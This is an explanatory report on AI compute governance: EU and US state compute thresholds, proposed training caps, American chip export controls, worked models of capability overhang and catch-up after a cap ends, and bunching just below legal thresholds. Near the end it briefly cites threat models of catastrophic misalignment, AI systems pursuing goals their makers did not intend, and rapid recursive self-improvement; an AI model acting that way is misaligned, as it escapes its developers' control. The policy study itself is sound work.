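# Overhangs created by compute caps, thresholds and export controls

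## Compute thresholds, compute caps and chip export controls

Training a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or "compute", which comes from specialised chips that only a few companies can design or make. Compute is therefore one of the few inputs to AI that a government can measure and control. The European Union and several American states impose obligations on developers whose training runs use more than a set amount of compute. Some campaigners and researchers want a cap on the compute used in any training run. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

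One objection to such limits is that they create an overhang. While a limit holds, developers may keep accumulating chips, data, money and better methods that they can't fully use. Once the limit ends or someone finds a way around it, they could use everything at once, and capabilities would jump instead of rising gradually. A related objection is that scarcity leads developers to use compute more efficiently, which offsets part of the limit's effect. Both objections have serious replies, and weighing them requires a few definitions and some arithmetic.

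### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP is one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A model's training compute is the total number of operations that went into training it. Take a developer that runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, with each chip doing $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, which gives

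$$10^4 \times (4\times10^{14}) \times (8.64\times10^6) \approx 3.5\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The example counts "useful" operations because a chip's advertised speed is a peak, and in a real run the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Nvidia rates its H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, at about $10^{15}$ operations a second in the number format usual for training, so the example assumes that the developer gets about 40% of the peak. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) omit this correction for simplicity and calculate that one older A100 chip, running at its full 312 trillion operations a second, does $1.9\times10^{20}$ FLOP in a week.

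The run in the example passes the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold in EU law on its 29th day. To reach the $10^{26}$ FLOP threshold in American state laws, the developer would have to continue the run for a total of 289 days or start with about 29,000 chips.

FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount to the distance a car has travelled. People often confuse the two. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of AI laws from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines FLOPs as operations per second. The confusion matters because a law can also set a threshold for speed. Besides its threshold for training runs, the 2023 US executive order required reports on computing clusters above a certain capacity per second, regardless of how their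 owners used them.

Lawmakers also have to decide which operations count. Developers first train a model on a huge body of data (pre-training) and then refine it, either by fine-tuning on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its own attempts. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They write that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that other firms often repeat it on a finished model, which makes a running count impractical. But they cite estimates that refinements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The EU and California chose to count the later stages. That now looks like the better choice, because developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024.

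### Algorithmic efficiency, effective compute and overhang

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises as researchers find better model designs, better training methods and better uses of data. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, relative to a base year:

$$C_{\text{eff}}(t) = C(t)\times A(t), \qquad A(\text{base year}) = 1.$$

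*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates, now some years old, that better algorithms are equivalent to doubling the training budget every nine months. As an illustration, suppose a ceiling holds every training run at $10^{25}$ FLOP for three years. $C$ stays fixed while $A$ doubles four times, growing sixteenfold, so by the end a run of that size is equivalent to one of $1.6\times10^{26}$ FLOP using the base year's methods. Whether $A$ would keep growing at that pace is disputed, because researchers also need compute to find and test better algorithms.

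Heim and Koessler consider effective compute a better guide to risk than the raw number of operations, but much harder to measure. This difficulty helps explain why the laws count raw operations.

An overhang is how far developers could quickly raise capabilities if a government lifted a limit or they evaded it. It includes chips already in a data centre and promising methods that nobody has yet tried at full scale, but not a chip factory that would take four years to build. A limit that binds in only one country can create a regional overhang there, and releasing that overhang would change the country's standing against its rivals as well as the general level of AI.

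### What each kind of limit forbids

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A developer that accepts those duties may train a model of any size, so training runs can keep growing as chips, money, data and skilled staff become more plentiful and algorithms improve. A threshold alone therefore seems unlikely to create much of an overhang. It is more likely to lead some developers to stay just below the threshold to avoid the duties.

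A compute cap is a ceiling that nobody may exceed, and it can apply to training runs or to hardware. A cap on training runs would still let companies buy chips, which they also need to serve their users. For a widely used system, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the compute used to answer users can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude. Ordinary commercial demand would therefore increase the stock of chips available for a giant training run when the cap ended, even if nobody planned to hoard them. A cap on hardware would prevent this but would also restrict everyday use of AI. Neither kind of cap limits growth in data, algorithms, money or staff.

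A chip export control forbids selling advanced chips to certain countries or users, or requires a licence for it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the American controls on China cover advanced graphics processors and chipmaking equipment. They also restrict skilled labour to a small extent, by barring Americans from supporting advanced Chinese chip plants. But a Chinese laboratory can still raise money, gather data, hire researchers and improve its algorithms, and Chinese manufacturers can make their own chips. An export control mostly leads to a build-up of skill at using chips, whereas a cap on training runs would leave a stock of chips ready for use.

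### The thresholds in law

Five compute thresholds have mattered so far. Two of them are in force in December 2026.

| Measure | Line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ FLOP | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | $10^{26}$ operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | In force since January 2026 |
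| New York RAISE Act | $10^{26}$ operations | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | $10^{26}$ operations | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Under the EU act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A lower threshold of $10^{23}$ FLOP triggers lighter duties on documentation and copyright. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose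 fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The EU amended the act in 2026, chiefly to postpone its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an official timeline updated to October 2026. The amendments rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to them, and that would include the $10^{25}$ threshold. The Commission can change the threshold by itself, through a delegated act, and has been under pressure to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, although Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. No revision had appeared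 by early December.

The 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government of training runs above $10^{26}$ operations, share the results of safety tests and report how they protected the finished model from theft. President Trump revoked the order when he took office, but state law still uses its threshold. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the California statute, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish a transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

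New York enacted its law in December 2025 and amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that both states use the same compute threshold. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that also requires yearly outside audits. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts had not passed when CSIS compared them in June. All the state laws face some legal risk because a December 2025 federal executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) reported in August that it was not yet clear whether the task force would target the California, New York and Illinois laws.

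CSIS, drawing on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above $10^{26}$ FLOP in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$. The true numbers are almost certainly higher, because developers seldom publish their training compute. The numbers are also rising fast as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest runs grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about twenty months.

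Governor Gavin Newsom of California gave the best-known objection to thresholds in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, which had a $10^{26}$ threshold. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. They argue that it should serve only as a first filter, and that closer tests of the model itself should determine what precautions follow. Compute suits this role because a developer can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can verify it, and it spares small companies. A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold but imposes lighter duties.

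Rising efficiency is the harder problem for a fixed threshold, since models just below it can do more each year. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, but they don't think it is obvious whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Evidence that the models above it are fairly harmless would be a reason to raise it, as would the growing number of companies of modest size that cross it. California's Department of Technology must advise by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether the state's definition still fits the frontier.

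None of these laws caps training compute, and no law in force sets a general cap. The nine frameworks that CSIS compared all rely on duties such as safety plans, risk assessments and disclosure. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to a cap in its wording. It bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state from January 2027 unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a fee. Developers that do both may still train models of any size.

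In November 2026, a Californian state report recommended a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Such a cap would limit one kind of research, regardless of how many operations it involved. The state has not yet turned the recommendation into law.

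### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The United States began limiting sales of chip technology to China before the current wave of AI. *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025) counted six years of these limits by mid-2025. Controls specifically on AI chips began in October 2022, and their main steps are as follows.

- **October 2022:** The Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the technology for making them, a policy that ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025), written by critics at a technology think tank, calls largely a failure from the start.
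- **October 2023:** The Commerce Department redrew its performance limits and so caught chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just under the old ones.
- **December 2024:** The department added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on, and more kinds of chipmaking equipment.
- **January 2025:** In its last days the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion" rule, which extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world.
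- **April 2025:** The Trump administration began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.
- **May 2025:** The administration announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.
- **August 2025:** It started to grant licences for the H20 in return for a share of the revenue.
- **December 2025:** President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.
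- **January 2026:** The Commerce Department wrote that decision into its rules, with a case-by-case review of each application.
- **November 2026:** A new rule extended licensing to advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported.

The US government has also applied export controls to AI models. According to CSIS, a June 2026 directive blocked anyone who was not a US citizen from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

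The policy has not moved in one direction, partly because people disagree about how soon very powerful AI will arrive. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the value of the chip controls depends on whether transformative AI is two or three years away or a decade or more. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser controls on the assumption that it is a decade or more away. If it is only two or three years away, a delay of even a year or two could matter a great deal.

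### Accumulation, scarcity and the end of a limit

Whether a limit leads to a jump depends on whether capacity accumulates while the limit holds, which no statute settles. Under a cap on training runs, chips would probably accumulate because companies need many of them to serve their users. Under an export control, the restricted country may have few spare chips, and any accumulation depends on how far its methods and its own chip industry have advanced.

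Chinese laboratories under American chip export controls are the obvious case for studying whether scarce compute makes laboratories more efficient. The comparison is imperfect because laboratories with plenty of compute also benefit from every efficiency improvement, and they may benefit more once a method is public.

A government can lift a limit all at once, loosen it in steps, or leave it formally in place while developers get around it by training abroad or buying through intermediaries. The US government abandoned the diffusion rule four months after publishing it, and a sale that needed a new licence in April 2025 was going ahead under one by that autumn. Anyone planning to comply with a limit, or to profit from its end, has to guess how it will end.

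## How a limit on training compute can store up a later jump

The argument that a compute cap leads to a jump has three premises: that unused capacity builds up while the cap holds, that developers can later use it to get back to roughly where they would have been without the cap, and that the cap ends suddenly or someone evades it. If any of these fails, the jump shrinks or disappears.

Zach Stein-Perlman examined these conditions in *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. He treats a cap on training compute as the clearest example of a policy that might create an overhang. But he thinks people greatly exaggerate when they say slowing AI would backfire for this reason, because the conditions may not hold even for a cap.

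### Catching up or resuming

Under the catch-up model, progress has an underlying trend line, and developers return to it once a limit ends. Under the resumption model, progress continues at its old rate from where it stood when the limit ended. If a government stopped all progress for three years, the catch-up model would predict three years' worth of progress almost immediately after the stop ended, while the resumption model would predict that everyone stays three years behind permanently. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

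A developer held back by a limit on training compute may be able to catch up once the limit is lifted, because chipmakers improve their chips and researchers publish better methods in the meantime. Stein-Perlman suggests asking how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it in 2018 with the same amount of compute. If it would have been nearly as good, capability depends mainly on compute, and a developer with enough chips could catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the developer would also need what people learned in the intervening years, some of which they may have learned only by building large models.

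This is one reason to expect resumption. Stein-Perlman points out that a $10^{28}$ FLOP run would go better for a laboratory that had done a $10^{27}$ FLOP run a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. A laboratory that went straight from $10^{26}$ to $10^{28}$ would face the problems of both sizes at once, in a run too expensive to repeat.

He also describes several ways in which AI progress leads to more progress. Better models speed up research, earn money for the next round of chips, attract investors and talented staff, and generate useful data. A cap weakens all of these effects. Frightening capabilities can also turn the public or governments against AI, but he thinks the feedback helps progress on balance. Developers would therefore end a capped period with fewer of these benefits than they would have had without the cap. How much they lose depends on the type of cap,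 because a cap on training runs would still let researchers use existing models. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, and a cap on run size wouldn't directly stop that.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, derives a partial catch-up from growing compute alone. The model covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. Research goes faster as models become more capable, and its speed also rises with the square root of the compute that a laboratory devotes to it. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months. If it stops its capability research for $\delta$ months, starting at month $z$, but keeps acquiring chips, a later milestone that it would have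 reached at month $t_0$ arrives at month $t_p$, where

$$e^{\gamma t_p} = e^{\gamma t_0} + e^{\gamma z}\left(e^{\gamma\delta}-1\right)$$

and $\gamma$ is half the growth rate of compute, or about 0.058 a month. With these numbers, a 12-month pause at the very beginning moves the last milestone from month 18 to about month 23. The laboratory recovers nearly seven of the 12 lost months, and once it restarts it covers the whole distance in 11 months instead of 18. It doesn't recover the rest because it can't get back the research it would have done while it waited.

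There is little historical evidence to check these models against. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a trend that stopped for outside reasons and then quickly caught up to where it would have been. He found one partial case, the land speed record. World War II halted progress in 1939, and there was no major advance until a jet-engined car first took the record in 1963. The record then rose very quickly for two years, but stalled again without quite reaching its old trend line. A commenter suggested the US Navy as another example, because it built few ships under the naval treaties between the wars and then built a huge fleet of aircraft carriers. Heninger found that the tonnage data was off by as much as a factor of ten in places. He also thought that navies grow mainly in response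 to the international situation.

Heninger concludes that overhang is uncommon and shouldn't be the default expectation for AI. But few of the several hundred graphs test for overhang, because governments have rarely stopped a technology while its most important input kept improving. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog suggests that AI might differ because progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by compute, which gets cheaper whether or not anyone pauses. The land speed record, the only case with a rebound, also relied on an input that improved independently, since the better engines came from aviation.

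### A three-year cap in numbers

Suppose a government freezes the size of the largest training run for three years. Without the cap, runs would have grown fourfold a year. Algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year either way, and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute starts at 1. After three years it stands at

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{without the cap:}\quad & 4^3\times 3^3 = 64\times 27 = 1{,}728\\
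\text{under the cap:}\quad & 1\times 3^3 = 27\\
\text{just after removal:}\quad & 2.5^3\times 3^3 \approx 15.6\times 27 \approx 422
\end{aligned}$$

The cap has prevented a 64-fold increase in run size. When it ends, developers can use the chips already in data centres to increase run size 16-fold, as soon as they can finish a new run. That run is still about a quarter of the size it would have been without a cap. Uncapped, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so a fourfold gap is about seven months of progress. Three years of restriction therefore delay progress by about seven months, and they end with a jump equal to about 13 months of ordinary progress.

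The 16-fold figure assumes that the largest run uses the same share of the chips, for the same length of time, as when the cap began, but the jump might be larger. Without a cap, runs grow faster than the chip stock partly because developers give training a larger share of their chips. Epoch AI expected in 2025 that this rising share could keep runs growing fivefold a year for another year or two even if chip purchases slowed. A developer willing to turn away customers could use four times the old share on the day the cap ended and make the full 64-fold jump. Few would want to lose that revenue for long, but a single run lasts only a few months.

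The table changes one assumption at a time. The last column compares each case with the same uncapped path, where algorithms always improve threefold a year.

| Case | Effective compute before removal | Immediate rise in run size | Effective compute after removal | Delay against the uncapped path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 27 | 16-fold | 422 | 7 months |
| Developers quadruple training's share of chips | 27 | 64-fold | 1,728 | None |
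| Algorithms slow to twofold a year under the cap | 8 | 16-fold | 125 | 13 months |
| Chip output frozen at its starting rate | 27 | 3.7-fold | 101 | 14 months |
| No new chips | 27 | None | 27 | 20 months |
| Cap never ends | 27 | None | Still 27 at three years | 20 months and growing |

If a lack of compute slowed algorithmic progress, the cap would be more effective, but the later jump would be exactly as large. Developers use better algorithms as they find them, even in capped runs, so no unused improvements accumulate. The exception is methods that help only in runs larger than the cap allows. Developers could store these up, but the example leaves them out.

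Capping chip output reduces the jump much more, but some of it remains because factories held to their starting rate still add chips every year. After three years, the stock is 3.7 times its original size. Only a halt to new chips removes the jump completely.

A cap on training compute causes a later jump only if it ends suddenly. The size of the jump then depends almost entirely on the stock of chips and how much of it developers are willing to use.

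Some estimates of the jump are far higher. In the comments on *Against argument from overhang risk*, a post that defends pauses, one reader calculated that a three-year pause would end with a 32,000-fold jump, by multiplying a 64-fold improvement in hardware, a 64-fold improvement in algorithms and an eightfold increase in spending. The hardware figure assumes three new generations of Nvidia's gaming cards in three years, when the company had been releasing one about every two years. More importantly, the calculation includes algorithms, although the reader expected only the largest runs to stop, so smaller models would have shown those improvements year by year. Without the algorithmic improvements, the jump is 512-fold, which is still very large and depends on the generous hardware assumption.

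### Chips for serving customers

A cap might also reduce chip purchases. *Against argument from overhang risk* makes the general version of this argument. If developers can't train larger models, they have less reason to pay for chips, data centres and research, and fewer people enter the field. Many of these inputs also depend on one another in sequence. Slowing only one of them might lead to a spike after the pause, but slowing them all would leave developers with most of the work still to do. Heninger makes a similar point about chips. Jet engines kept improving while the land speed record stood still because very fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, whereas AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors.

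Several readers of *Against argument from overhang risk* replied that companies would still need chips to serve their customers, and the reply is more convincing now than in 2023. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) includes the option of a temporary pause that would require companies to spend all their compute on serving outside customers, so that they could keep earning revenue. This would also give them a reason to keep buying chips.

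The chip market has grown quickly enough for this to matter. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but the evidence isn't statistically significant. According to Epoch's November 2026 figures, total capacity grew 2.6-fold over a year, close to the rate in the worked example, and capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

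None of these figures shows how many chips companies would have bought under a cap. Purchases would probably slow somewhat, because chips that would have gone into ever larger training runs could serve customers instead, and models that improved only through better algorithms might attract new customers more slowly. But a moderate slowdown wouldn't prevent a jump. If the chip stock doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, it would still be eight times larger after three years. At 1.5-fold a year, it would be 3.4 times larger. The jump would be small only if the cap stopped most of the growth in the chip market, which seems unlikely while businesses are paying for AI services.

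Purchases lost to a cap would matter more later on, because larger amounts of compute take longer to obtain. Epoch AI estimates that developers can rent a modest number of chips almost immediately and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, while a new data centre takes one or two years and a new cutting-edge chip factory takes four or five. Overall, it estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. Developers could therefore catch up quickly using chips that are already installed, but a factory that nobody built because of the cap would hold them back for years after the cap ended. Training compute would follow the catch-up model at first and the resumption model after that.

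### How a cap might end

Stein-Perlman lists several ways a cap could disappear suddenly. It might expire, or meet a preset condition for ending. Legislators might repeal it because they changed their minds about the risks or because a rival country made a frightening advance. A court might strike it down. Developers might evade it by moving abroad or hiding large training runs. He finds a sudden end plausible but far from inevitable.

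Heninger doubts it more strongly. Governments find it easier to enact a rule than to repeal one, and when a temporary ban comes up for renewal, the coalition that won it usually still exists, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. When bans do end, some restrictions tend to survive. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). Scientists resumed the work after a conference in 1975, but under strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the halt.

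AI policy has been less stable than this so far. A new president can undo executive actions without Congress, and the new administration dropped both the 2023 executive order and the diffusion rule soon after taking office. A cap set by statute would probably last longer, and one set by treaty might last longer still.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades, until developers can build it safely. The overhang from such an agreement would become a jump only if the agreement failed, but that jump could be very large because the stock of chips compounds while the cap lasts. In the worked example, doubling the length of the cap from three years to six would square the immediate rise in run size, from about 16-fold to 244-fold.

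Tom Davidson makes this argument about Plan A in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026). Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a deal between the United States and China. It would restrain software progress from about 2030 rather than cap training compute, because its designers think that larger models built with familiar methods are easier to make safe. Davidson calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than if nobody had made the deal. A collapse in 2040 would make it about 600 times faster, so a process that might have taken a year could take a day.

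Under Plan A, algorithms would accumulate too. Companies would publish their new methods, and an international body would forbid the dangerous ones. Anyone who broke the deal could use all the forbidden methods at once, and more companies and countries would have enough chips to try. Davidson would rather freeze hardware first and let software improve slowly, which corresponds to the table row with no new chips.

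His speeds are probably too high. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute isn't the only input to research. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, extra chips don't shorten the wait. To fit a year's progress into a day, AI systems would have to get around nearly every such delay immediately, without first testing their workarounds. The objection is persuasive against a factor of 600 but much weaker against a factor of five or ten. The AI Futures Project itself accepts the basic worry, and warns in *How to pace the US frontier* that unused compute could lead to a very fast takeoff once an international agreement dissolves.

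### How better algorithms erode a fixed cap

A cap that never ends avoids the jump but gradually loses its grip. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor $a$ each year, a capped run matches one that was $k$ times larger when the cap began after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln a}\ \text{years}.$$

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run at the cap will match a run that used ten times as much compute with the original algorithms after 2.1 years, and one that used a hundred times as much after 4.2 years. If efficiency only doubles each year, the times are 3.3 and 6.6 years. A government that capped runs at $10^{25}$ FLOP because it considered $10^{27}$ FLOP models dangerous would therefore have between four and seven years before capped runs reached the same level.

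These times compare a capped run with a larger model that uses the methods of the cap's first year. A developer that ignored the cap and used the latest methods would still be ahead by the full difference in size. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improvements work equally well at every scale. If the best ones work only in larger runs, a capped developer would take longer to catch up.

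To keep effective compute constant, a government would have to tighten the cap as fast as algorithms improved. If they improved threefold a year, a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP would have to fall to $3.7\times10^{23}$ after three years. Many more organisations can afford a run of that size, and, as Stein-Perlman notes, small runs are much harder to monitor than large ones. A government that leaves the cap unchanged still gains time. In the worked example, capped developers need 6.8 years to reach the effective compute that uncapped developers reach in three.

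### A later arrival against a faster finish

Supporters of a cap can accept that a jump would follow and still favour the cap. In the basic example, effective compute is 422 after the jump, but would have been 1,728 without the cap. Even full catch-up only brings developers level with the path they would have followed anyway. Until then, AI is less capable than it would have been, and people have longer to prepare. *Against argument from overhang risk* adds that a pause clearly helps if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during it. On this view, the delay is the main effect and the overhang is a side effect, and anyone who thinks the overhang matters more has to show it.

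Critics answer that time matters more at some stages than at others. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend) lies in scenarios where capabilities jump suddenly. After a jump, people have less time to see what a system is doing, work out how to improve it and step in. Stein-Perlman also thinks time is more valuable near the end, when researchers have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like. If so, gaining a year while models are still fairly weak doesn't make up for losing six months at the most dangerous stage.

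The worked example shows what this disagreement depends on. Suppose the critical stage lies between 100 and 1,000 units of effective compute. Without a cap, developers enter it after about 22 months and leave it 11 months later. With the cap, they are still at 27 units when the three years end. They then jump into the middle of the stage and leave it about four months later. The cap delays the end of the critical stage by seven months, but it also shortens the time spent in it by seven months.

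If the critical stage runs from 500 to 5,000 instead, the jump ends just short of it. Developers then spend 11 months in that stage with or without the cap, so the cap delays them by seven months without shortening their time there. If the stage runs from 30 to 300, they jump past it from one model to the next. A cap is therefore most dangerous if it ends when models are just short of the critical stage, and nobody knows in advance where that stage begins. A cap that stays in place gives the most time, because developers would need 25 months to get from 100 to 1,000 through better algorithms alone.

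*Against argument from overhang risk* argues that developers probably could not use up an overhang in only a few months. If using it up took as long as the critical stage would have lasted without a cap, the cap would not shorten that stage. Such a delay was a reasonable expectation in 2023, when laboratories were short of chips. It is less reliable if the chips are already installed and serving customers, since a developer could switch many of them to training without building anything.

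Gan shows that the source of the danger determines whether a slower passage through the critical stage is safer. Critics of caps also tend to assume that it is. Some of the danger may build up with every month that a dangerous model is in use, and some may come with each step to a stronger one. Fast progress after a pause reduces the first kind. In Gan's scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% at full speed, and a 12-month pause at the start lowers it by almost five percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing in the meantime. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance, because the world then spends the extra year with a more dangerous model. These numbers rest on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not on measurements, and assume that a step to a stronger model is no more dangerous when developers take it quickly. If rushed steps are more dangerous, as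 Belrose believes, the benefit of an early pause could disappear.

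## Keeping chips and training runs just below a legal line

A developer planning a training run just above a compute threshold can accept the legal duties or make the run slightly smaller. Chip designers face a harsher choice, because they can sell a chip to China if it falls just under an export limit but not if it falls just over. Companies that stay below a line hold back some capacity, which they might release if the line were raised.

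### Bunching at a notch

Economists have mostly studied this behaviour in taxpayers. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016), a review of the research, distinguishes kinks, where the tax rate on each additional unit of income changes, from notches, where the total tax bill jumps. Pakistan's income tax had notches in the 2000s, because a taxpayer who entered a higher bracket paid the higher rate on all their income.

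Suppose the rate is 10% up to 100,000 rupees and 12% on everything once income passes that line. Someone who earns exactly 100,000 keeps 90,000. Someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 88,880, and has to earn about 102,270 to get back to 90,000. Anyone between those two incomes could work less and take home more. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, call this the dominated range. If the rate rises from $t$ to $t+\Delta t$ at income $y^*$, its width is

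$$\Delta y = \frac{y^*\,\Delta t}{1-t-\Delta t}.$$

If people could set their incomes freely, nobody would be in this range, and many would cluster at the line. Some people who would otherwise have earned more than 102,270 would also cluster there, since they may prefer to work less for a slightly lower income.

To measure the crowd, Kleven and Waseem sort taxpayers into bins 100 rupees wide and count them. They leave out the bins around the line, fit a smooth curve to the others, and extend the curve across the gap to estimate how many people each bin would have held without the notch. The excess mass is the difference between the actual count $c_j$ and the estimated count $\hat c_j$, added up over the bins just below the line:

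$$B=\sum_{j}\left(c_j-\hat c_j\right).$$

The bins just above the line should show a matching shortage. The researchers also had to correct for people's habit of reporting round numbers, which creates clusters unrelated to tax.

The Pakistani records covered every personal income tax filer from 2006 to 2008, and showed large, sharp clusters of self-employed people below every notch. But about 90% of the wage earners who would have been in a dominated range stayed there, as did 50 to 80% of the self-employed, apparently because many didn't understand the incentive or couldn't easily adjust. When a 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule without notches, the clusters at the old notches disappeared.

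### The cost of a slightly smaller run

A developer can control its training compute more precisely than most people can control their income, because it chooses the number of chips and the number of days. It gives up some performance if it trains less. Loss measures how badly a language model predicts text, and the reducible part is what more training can remove. Suppose reducible loss $L$ falls with compute to the power 0.05. Then cutting a run from $1.2\times10^{25}$ to $0.99\times10^{25}$ FLOP, just under the EU threshold, changes it by

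$$\frac{L_{\text{smaller}}}{L_{\text{planned}}}=\left(\frac{1.2}{0.99}\right)^{0.05}\approx 1.01,$$

an increase of about 1%. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the developer makes up the difference in about two months. Cutting a run tenfold raises reducible loss by about 12%, and takes about two years to make up.

The cost of legal duties also matters more to a developer just above the line than to one far above it. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for each H100-class chip, a $10^{25}$ FLOP run costs about $14 million. If the legal duties cost $1 million, the developer planning $1.2\times10^{25}$ FLOP would pay about $4 million instead of $3 million for the last 1% of improvement, and might decide to keep the run below the line. A developer planning $10^{26}$ FLOP would already be spending about $125 million on the compute above the line, so another $1 million would make almost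 no difference to its decision.

Only developers whose training runs are near the legal line have much reason to shrink them. Even some of these developers will have little reason to, because much of the cost of compliance comes with a company's first covered model. A laboratory that has already hired evaluators and written its risk procedures can rely on them again for the next model.

The duties could matter more as chips get cheaper. If the price of a $10^{25}$ FLOP run fell to $3 million and the duties still cost $1 million, they would add a third to the bill. Smaller developers could then afford such a run, and they would have less money for lawyers and testing.

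### Chips designed for the Chinese market

Manufacturers can bunch at a threshold more easily than taxpayers can, because they design the product that the regulator measures. In *Car notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2012) found that carmakers fine-tuned their fuel-economy ratings to just qualify for better treatment under American taxes and labels. Nvidia did something similar when it designed chips for China.

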